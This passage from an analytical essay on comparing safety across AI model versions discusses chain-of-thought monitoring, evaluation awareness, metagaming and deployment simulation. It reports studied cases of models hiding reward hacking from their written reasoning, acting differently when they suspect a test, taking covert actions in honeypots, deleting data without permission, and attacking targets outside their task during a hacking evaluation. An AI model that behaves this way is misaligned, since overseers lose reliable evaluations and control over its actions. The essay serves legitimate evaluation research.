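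Training can cause this directly when a monitor relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

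Those percentages measure different things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The shortcuts are cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting the way a task is graded. The 61% is the relative fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, not in how often the model hacked. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks themselves, at the beginning and end of training. In the solutions that the model submitted, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

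The counts below roughly estimate what a monitor reading the reasoning would have recorded, starting from 100 hacks at the beginning of training. They assume the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks.

| | Beginning | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | +310% |

A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have shown a 10% improvement while hacking got worse by about a quarter. A monitor that searched for the terms themselves would have shown a much larger improvement.

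Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the comparison is between two points in one training run, not two released versions. A developer is unlikely to repeat this exact mistake knowingly, and Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But the penalty was accidental, and the problem showed up only when the solutions were checked as well as the reasoning.

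Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for this skill did not yet exist. A monitor validated on one version's reasoning may therefore work less well on another's, even if no one trained either version to hide anything.

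### Transcripts that mention a test

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its test scores will overstate how safe it is in use. A natural response is to compare the two model versions only on transcripts that don't contain such a remark.

The worry has some basis. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from covertly working against their developers' wishes. They examined o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that occasionally wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in a 2026 OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that these statements had a causal effect on how often the model misbehaved.

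Silent transcripts also look more like real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored even though the scenario gives it no reason to. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, compared with more than half of the samples in some of their safety tests.

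But training changes how often a model mentions a test, so dropping those transcripts removes different cases from each version. During one stretch of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of safety-test samples in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers at Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that stated awareness of being tested nearly doubled from one open model, OLMo-3, to its successor, OLMo-3.1. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the models share data and earlier training stages, and OLMo-3.1 differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

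Suppose two versions are tested on 1,000 scenarios, of which 800 are realistic and 200 are obviously artificial. Each version misbehaves in 10% of the realistic scenarios and 2% of the artificial ones, or 84 scenarios in all. They behave identically except that the newer version remarks on the test in every artificial scenario and the older version never does.

| | Older version | Newer version |
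|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Only silent transcripts | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Only transcripts that mention a test | none | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The newer version looks worse on silent transcripts, though its behaviour has not changed. It also misbehaves five times as often when it is silent as when it remarks, because artificial scenarios produce both more remarks and less misbehaviour. The remarks themselves have no effect in this example, so the difference is not evidence that awareness makes the model behave better.

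If artificial scenarios produced more misbehaviour instead, the bias would reverse. If the misbehaviour rate in those scenarios were 20%, both versions would misbehave in 12% of all transcripts, but the newer one would appear to improve to 10% once the developer dropped the transcripts that mention a test. This is a realistic possibility. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found its highest rates of stated awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions.

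One of OpenAI's tests shows a shared cause of this kind. The model answers a set of questions after learning that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In a second variant, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment, which removes that reason. During training, the model came to talk about the evaluation more in the first variant but not in the second. The incentive to misbehave also led the model to talk about the evaluation.

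In the same test, the published totals don't determine how often each model misbehaved in samples without metagaming. Between a late stage of o3's capabilities training and the released model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer who dropped every sample with metagaming would keep 76.5% of the earlier model's samples and 45.5% of the released model's. If all the misaligned actions were in the dropped samples, the misbehaviour rate in the remaining samples would be zero for both models. If none were, it would be 2.2% for the earlier model and 23.7% for the released one. The split could differ between the models, so the total rise of 9.1 points is compatible with anything from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 23.7 points in the remaining samples.

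### What a silent transcript can hide

Even without these shifts, the silent group would be a poor stand-in for a model unaware of the test, because a model can react to a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a harmless Python coding habit, more often in contexts that looked like tests than in those that looked like real use. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in the test-like contexts. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

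Because Montoya and colleagues built the gap into these models, their experiment shows that awareness can affect behavior without being stated, but not how often this happens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to an ordinary safety comparison. After training on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed, models scored safer on safety benchmarks without ever saying that they were being tested. Dropping transcripts in which a model said it was being tested would have removed nothing, so the score would have stayed just as inflated.

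It is also unclear what a fall in stated awareness means when safety training causes it. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late stage of capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The fall in misaligned actions is a real improvement on that test. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down, and the answer affects whether the improvement would carry over to situations the model believes are unmonitored.

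The classifier that sorts the transcripts can also become less accurate as the model's wording changes. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to mean whoever or whatever was grading it, and noticing this took extensive manual reading. A classifier tuned to the older version's phrases could miss many of the newer version's remarks and put those transcripts in the silent group.

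Transcripts that mention a test also differ from one another. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about following instructions. If a newer version makes the same number of remarks but more of them concern boundaries, its aware transcripts will look safer even if each kind of remark has the same effect as before.

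### Changing awareness by experiment

To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to change it themselves and keep the rest of the test the same. They can then compare all the transcripts with the change to all the transcripts without it, so that the model's remarks no longer determine which cases are in each group.

One method is to insert a sentence about being tested into a model's reasoning, or cut one out, and let the model continue from there. As a control, researchers insert an unrelated sentence in the same place, because any interruption might change the answer. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open-weight models and found little effect on most benchmarks. A sentence placed a third of the way through the reasoning barely changed anything, whereas one at the very start made answers about political statements 11.3 points more likely to be noncommittal.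 This suggests that the models often settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, the remark is a by-product of the decision, and splitting outputs by whether they contain such a remark wrongly treats it as coming first. However, the models rarely behaved unsafely on the safety benchmark to begin with, so there was little room for awareness to make them safer.

Other experiments did find an effect. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), also summarized in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that stated awareness inflated Kimi K2.5's refusal rates on FORTRESS. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, researchers inserted 11 sentences into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of them changed compliance in the predicted direction. The results are easier to reconcile if the effect varies by model and by the kind of remark, since sentences that raise compliance and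 sentences that lower it could cancel out in an average.

One weakness of editing is that a model may notice it, which would give the model a new reason to suspect a test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell their own earlier replies in a conversation from replacements. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Almost none of the models mentioned the replacement when asked only to continue the conversation. Those experiments replaced whole replies, and a single sentence inserted into the reasoning may be harder to spot.

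A simpler method is to change the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how far models' own values silently bias their answers. Answers that came with a mention of testing were somewhat less biased than the others. In a separate experiment, every prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior", and bias fell greatly for almost all the models. Anyone relying only on the first comparison would have badly underestimated how much telling a model about a test can change its behaviour.

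The researchers also argue that silent awareness of the test probably does not explain the models' original bias, because telling a model what it already knew should have made no difference. This is reasonable if awareness is all or nothing, but a model with a vague suspicion could still react to having it confirmed. The note may also work partly as an instruction to be careful, rather than by changing the model's belief about being tested.

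A third method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so its results moved closer to those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

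That suggests part of Sonnet 4.5's lead in the test depended on recognizing that the scenarios were artificial. The evidence is not conclusive, because a feature that responds to suspicious content could also help a model recognize a scam or a manipulative request in real use. Suppressing it would then remove some genuine safety along with the model's awareness of being tested.

A developer can measure how much of a newer version's lead depends on awareness by running both versions on every prompt, with and without the intervention. Suppose the misbehaviour rates are as follows.

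| | Normal run | Awareness suppressed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Newer version | 4% | 9% | +5 |
| Newer minus older | −6 points | −2 points | +4 |

Two-thirds of the newer version's lead disappears when the developer suppresses awareness. No transcripts were dropped, so a change in how often each version talks about tests cannot produce this result by itself. But the comparison requires the suppression to work about equally well on both versions. Anthropic chose its features because they had grown during Sonnet 4.5's alignment training, and suppressing them in an older model might do very little, even if that model recognized tests in some other way. A developer who looked for features only in the newer version could therefore overstate how much of its lead came from awareness, for much the same reason that prompts picked from one version's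 failures bias the comparison against that version.

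## How well screened prompts forecast failures in real use

How much these distortions matter in practice depends on how a model behaves after release, which outsiders usually can't measure. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which directly tested whether the company's screened prompts had correctly forecast how failure rates would change when one model replaced another in ChatGPT. They compared the prompts' forecasts with those from a rival method that replays ordinary conversations using the new model.

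### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call the rival method deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from conversations with the model then in use and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model wrote the next reply, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking) checked it for each kind of failure. The share of replies that failed was the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real replies.

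The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic because the study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Nine of the disallowed-content categories also had a set of screened prompts in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which the researchers describe as production prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour. If the newer model failed on more of those prompts than the older one, the researchers counted that as a forecast that failures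 would rise in real use.

Three changes of model and nine categories give 27 comparisons.

| Change in the production failure rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Screened prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The first row is the study's main result. For large changes, the screened prompts did little better than chance, and simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. For smaller changes, the screened prompts did slightly better than simulation, though some of those changes were very small. Self-harm failures, for example, fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

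Before release, a developer can see only which changes a method forecasts, not which rates will actually change by 1.5 times. By the published figures, simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 (83%). Screened prompts forecast a change that large in 17 cases and got the direction right in 13 (76%). The gap between the methods is much smaller on this measure.

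The GPT-5.4 forecasts are also the only ones the researchers finalized before seeing the outcomes. For that release, each method correctly predicted seven of nine directions of change. Simulation was right about all four large changes, and the screened prompts were right about two.

### Forecasting the rates

Simulation also forecasts the failure rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

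That correlation is easy to achieve, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. In the GPT-5.4 results, the correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues publicly registered three predictions. They predicted that simulation would forecast rates better than repeating the previous model's rates, that it would also do better than estimates based on the screened prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above a stated frequency.

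They scored each rate forecast with a standard loss function. If p is the forecast and r is the rate observed after release,

loss = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate. For rare behaviours, being wrong by a given factor adds to the loss in proportion to how common the behaviour is. Forecasting half the true rate adds about 100 times as much loss for a behaviour seen in 100 of every 100,000 replies as for one seen in 1 of every 100,000. The average loss can therefore depend mostly on a few common behaviours.

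That happened in the comparison with the previous model's rates. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly higher loss on average, so the study does not support the first prediction (p = 0.66). Three categories account for most of the result.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4 in production | Simulation forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
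| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Researchers used simulations to forecast that this would become much rarer, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They mostly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real product. By simulating GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, they could separate those differences from changes in what users were asking. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since replaced the part of the system they suspect, but the 21-fold error limits how far a developer can trust any single forecast from the version they tested.

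They argue that simulation is more useful when rates change. It had a smaller error than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But using the previous model's rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. In the other nine categories, simulation had the smaller error in only three.

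### Turning screened scores into rates

Screened failure rates are far too high to use directly as forecasts of production failure rates, and no fixed ratio converts one to the other. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the screened failure rate for harassment rose by about a fifth, while the production rate more than doubled. For sexual content involving minors, the screened rate rose almost tenfold and the production rate about fourfold.

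The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(screened failure rate) + β

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's screened score to forecast its production rate. With only three points to fit two unknowns, noise can easily distort the estimates, so a bad forecast could come from errors in the fitted line as easily as from the prompts.

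Simulation beat these estimates in six of nine categories. To test whether its lower average loss could be due to chance, the researchers listed all 512 combinations of signs for the nine differences. In 24 of them, the average favoured simulation at least as much as the observed average did, which gives p = 0.047. But this p-value comes from the last of three rounds of analysis.

| Stage | Simulation against the previous rates | Simulation against screened prompts |
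|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, improved simulation, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a programming error in the screened estimates and a wrongly copied rate for fabricated facts. Both mistakes had favoured simulation, the researchers' own method, so correcting them did not help it. Even so, they say the final result of the comparison with the screened prompts should not count as confirming their prediction.

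The prediction about new behaviours, which used a threshold of about one reply in 35,000, did better. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases. An automated audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misalignment, though relying on this result assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. In a retrospective test, the audit of simulated traffic would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

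### Changing traffic and public conversations

The production failure rates used to judge both methods come from a different period for each model, so differences between the rates reflect changes in users and topics as well as in the model. OpenAI also updated system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, during these periods. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but in the categories that varied most, they varied more between models.

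Production changes are therefore an imperfect measure of Δ(target), which holds the mix of prompts fixed. A method could correctly identify which version is safer on the same prompts and still count as wrong when judged against production changes. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, because it may be closer to what the new model will receive.

The researchers also tested much older traffic by taking 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI once screened to test its o1 models, and having the newer models write the final replies. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than chance but still often wrong.

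Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Within each category, the WildChat and production rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.57. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with tool use or long tasks. This is unsurprising, since WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

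An outside researcher can use old public conversations to roughly estimate which failures are common, but those conversations are a weaker basis for deciding whether one model version is slightly safer than the last.

### Two kinds of result in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards

OpenAI now often publishes both kinds of evidence when it releases a model. The results below come from the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards, except the production rate for GPT-5.4, which comes from the study.

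| Change of model | Category | Failure rate on screened prompts | Failure rate in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Harassment | 21.0% to 17.8% | 0.063% (measured) to 0.056% (simulated) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Sexual content | 5.6% to 5.2% | 0.05% to 0.07% (both simulated) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Gore | 20.0% to 29.2% | No significant change (both simulated) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mental health | Not in this set | 0.03% to 0.02% (both simulated) |

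The two harassment results may agree only because the traffic figures compare a measured rate for GPT-5.4 with a simulated one for GPT-5.5. Simulation forecast 36.5 harassment failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 63.4. If simulation also underestimated GPT-5.5's rate, the true rate may have been higher than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.5 card that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

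The simulated harassment rates in the two cards, 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for Sol, are also not comparable. When OpenAI ran both models through the newer system, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. Almost all of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from the new way of measuring. The change in measurement also prevented OpenAI from checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

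The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol is more useful because OpenAI simulated both models with the same system. On average, OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content from each. The results on screened prompts are broadly consistent with this forecast, since OpenAI judged that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to their predecessors on everything except gore.

For sexual content, simulation shows a 40% increase, while the screened prompts show almost no change. Simulation may not be more reliable here, since in the study it got the direction of change wrong for sexual content in all three releases. OpenAI also used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing 11 categories, so it should expect about one false alarm.

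For gore, screened prompts and simulated traffic may differ only in sensitivity. The published scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, of which Sol failed 19 (29.2%) and GPT-5.5 failed 13 (20.0%). A gap of six prompts is weak evidence, but the two smaller GPT-5.6 models failed 40.0% and 41.5%, so chance is a less likely explanation for the higher failure rates across the whole family. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing more gore from Sol in simulated traffic too, in which case both methods would show Sol doing worse than GPT-5.5.

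In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that ChatGPT had been using. This time the screened prompts showed a clear rise in failures on sexual content, from 3.0% to 8.6%. The older model in this comparison differs from the one in the earlier simulation, so the rise may not support the simulation's result.

Simulation has had one apparent success since the study. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its staff, Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the older model's traffic.

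### Is screening to blame for the poor forecasts?

In the study, results from one collection of screened prompts poorly predicted large changes in ordinary traffic. The study doesn't show that screening caused the errors, because the screened sets also differed from the simulated traffic in size, age, difficulty and sometimes grading.

Three of the screened prompts' six misses on large changes were on extremism. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every extremism prompt, so the forecast was a tie each time, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Later models' scores are consistent with a set of only 53 prompts. A set that small and easy would probably have missed these changes however OpenAI had chosen the prompts. Without extremism, the screened prompts were right in seven of ten comparisons, and simulation was right in nine.

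The same problem affects the rate forecasts. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the screened prompts for extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted lines greatly underestimated its failure rates in production. These two categories account for about three-fifths of simulation's total advantage over the screened prompts.

Changes in measurement can also reverse a forecast. In the study's scores, GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.2 on hate (5.7% against 2.1%) and on sexual content involving minors (3.4% against 0.9%). Production rates rose in both categories, so both forecasts counted as correct. But the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, lists GPT-5.2's failure rates as 7.3% and 5.2% and leaves GPT-5.4's unchanged. With those scores, both forecasts would have been wrong, and the screened prompts would have correctly forecast five of the 13 large changes.

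GPT-5.5's failure rate for self-harm also rose, from 4.1% in its own card to 8.3% in the GPT-5.6 card. That change is bigger than the one between any two successive models in the GPT-5.5 card, possibly because OpenAI tests recent snapshots of older models, which can differ from the versions it released.

The errors don't match the bias expected from screening on the older version's failures either, which should make the newer version look too safe. Of the screened prompts' 11 misses, three were the extremism ties, five made the newer model look worse than it proved to be, and only three made it look better. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the screened failure rate rose in all eight of the other categories, although production rates fell in four of them. The screened rates in all eight then fell with GPT-5.2. Perhaps the screened prompts mostly measure a general tendency, such as how strictly a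 model treats openly harmful requests, which matters less in ordinary conversations.

This does not rule out a bias towards the newer version. If the failures used to build the sets came from models older than GPT-5, none of the versions in the study would have been at a disadvantage relative to the others. The study is therefore a poor test of what happens when a developer selects prompts using an older version and then uses that same version as the baseline.

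Awareness of being tested is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified nearly 100% of the traditional evaluations in the study as tests, but those were mostly coding, mathematics and constructed scenarios, whereas the screened prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested isn't a problem in its tests drawn from production.

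A model can still suspect that simulated traffic is a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra's release, Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol overall and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed awareness, although selecting those tasks depends on what both models wrote in their reasoning.

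To isolate the effect of screening, a researcher could take one large sample of ordinary conversations, have both model versions answer them, and grade every answer the same way. The researcher could then compare forecasts from the conversations that pass a screen with forecasts from a random selection of the same size. Williams and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Failures that ordinary traffic rarely shows

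Hard prompts would still be necessary even if simulations were perfect. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. In a billion conversations after release, it would happen about 100 times. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

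Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also note that harms that occur once in a million attempts will rarely surface in testing but almost inevitably appear after release. A developer can sometimes estimate such rates by testing riskier cases more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, but it first needs cases in which the failure occurs.

Past traffic also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult simulated hacking challenges. Internet access was apparently left on by accident, and the instructions did not specify whether Astra could use it. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 ordinary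 coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity level. The institute does not yet know how far Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the environment was fake, so the 12% rate of such attacks is not an estimate of the rate in real use. But it is a reason to investigate a danger that the traffic sample did not reveal.

A hard test can also serve as an early warning, even when the failure it measures is not very serious. The blogger thezvi isn't much troubled by gore that a user has asked for, but treats Sol's poor score on it as a warning because a developer that cannot control gore may have a wider problem. For most disallowed content, though, thezvi prefers failure rates in ordinary traffic to results on hard prompts.

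Some evidence also suggests that deliberately difficult tests can rank models in nearly the same order as ordinary conversations. Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat results for 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect common faults. The models came from several companies and generations, so many of the gaps between them were probably larger than the gap between a model and its immediate successor.

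## How prompts differ from trial patients

A trial patient usually receives one treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened on the other. A developer can send the same prompt to both model versions as many times as it likes, which makes selection effects much easier to measure. But an average over prompts is harder to interpret than an average over patients, because prompts don't come from a population that exists independently of the evaluation.

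### Giving one prompt to both versions

Medicine's nearest equivalent is the repeated cross-over trial. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes all four first-choice drugs for high blood pressure, one at a time, and takes two of them twice. Researchers need the repeats to tell whether a patient did better on one drug because of the drug itself or because of seasonal or day-to-day variation. According to *Response heterogeneity*, such trials are rare because they tend to be slow, expensive or unethical, and each treatment has to wear off before the next starts.

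Prompts avoid these problems as long as the model starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Suppose each version answers prompt x m times, and k0 of the older version's answers and k1 of the newer version's fail. Then k0/m estimates p0(x) and k1/m estimates p1(x). Each estimate has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p)/m]

where p is the true failure probability. If p is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 answers and 1.4 points with 1,000.

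The same method works for principal strata, the groups defined by whether a case would be selected under each treatment. Suppose a monitor flags the older version's answer to x with probability s0(x) and the newer version's with probability s1(x). Because the answers are independent, it flags both with probability s0(x) × s1(x) and only the newer version's with probability s1(x) × [1 − s0(x)]. Averaging these probabilities over all prompts gives the share in each group, which a trial cannot separate without further assumptions. One answer from each version per prompt is enough to estimate these shares, but not to tell which group each prompt belongs to.

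### Sorting prompts by a few answers

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts and each version fails on each prompt 30% of the time. A developer labels a prompt as a failure for a version if most of that version's answers to it fail. The expected group sizes, rounded, are as follows.

| Answers per version | Both fail | Only older fails | Only newer fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 490 |
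| 5 | 27 | 136 | 136 | 700 |
| 25 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 965 |

If each version answers each prompt once, the update seems to have fixed 210 prompts and broken another 210, although nothing has changed. As with prompts screened on recorded failures, testing both versions with fresh answers removes this false difference, but not the advantage one version gets when prompts are selected for the other's real weaknesses.

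Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this kind of noise by giving 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label in five tries, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B at that temperature, the label from a single answer matched the label based on many answers 90.3% of the time, so a developer who sorted prompts by one answer would put about one in ten in the wrong group. Only about 6% of that model's answers fully complied, so wrongly sorted prompts could make up much of any group labelled as failures.

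The noise also varied by category. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable by Larsen's definition, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Sorting errors will therefore be more common in categories where the line between safe and unsafe is unclear.

A better estimate of a single prompt's failure rate combines its own record with the results for other prompts. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends this for patients, with more weight on the individual's record as it grows. The Beta formula used earlier does the same for prompts. In the pool with a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, a prompt that failed three times out of five has an expected failure rate of 3.2/7, or 46%, instead of 60%. A prompt that never failed in five tries has an expected rate of 2.9% instead of zero.

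Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the developer wants to study the model at that setting. A model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 30% of the time at ordinary temperature will always answer it correctly at zero, which hides the failures that users would see.

### A difference between identical treatments

Even a correctly estimated effect in a stratum can mislead. In *Selection bias in the treatment effect for a principal stratum*, Qu, Ruberg and colleagues (2021) consider two treatments that work equally well for every patient. They show that the difference in outcomes between the treatments is generally not zero among patients who would be able to stay on the experimental one.

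In their simulation, chance affects a patient's health during the trial, and health affects both the final outcome and whether the patient drops out. They draw this chance variation separately for each treatment, so patients who would stay on the experimental treatment tend to be ones who would have good luck on it but only average luck on the control treatment. Selecting these patients makes the experimental treatment look better.

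This argument assumes that a patient's luck on one treatment is independent of their luck on the other. If a patient who had a bad month on one treatment would have had the same bad month on the other, the difference between the two outcomes would be zero in any subgroup. We cannot tell whether luck is independent or shared from a trial that observes each patient on only one treatment. For language models, independent luck is the natural assumption because each answer is a new random draw, so the argument fits prompts better than patients.

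Qu and colleagues also state that the effect is always zero in a stratum defined by both treatments, such as patients who would stay on either one. They derive this by symmetry from the premise that outcomes and adherence have the same distribution under each treatment. An example with 300 prompts shows that this premise is too weak to prove the claim.

| Prompts | Older version's answers | Newer version's answers |
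|---|---|---|
| 100 | Flagged, mild | Flagged, severe |
| 100 | Flagged, severe | Not flagged |
| 100 | Not flagged | Flagged, mild |

Each version has 100 mild flags, 100 severe flags and 100 unflagged answers, so the overall distributions are identical. But on the 100 prompts flagged under both versions, the newer version's answers are all severe and the older version's are all mild. The symmetry argument works only if swapping the two versions' labels leaves the whole table unchanged. This holds in the simulation by Qu and colleagues and for two versions that behave identically on every prompt, but it need not hold for two versions that are only equally safe on average.

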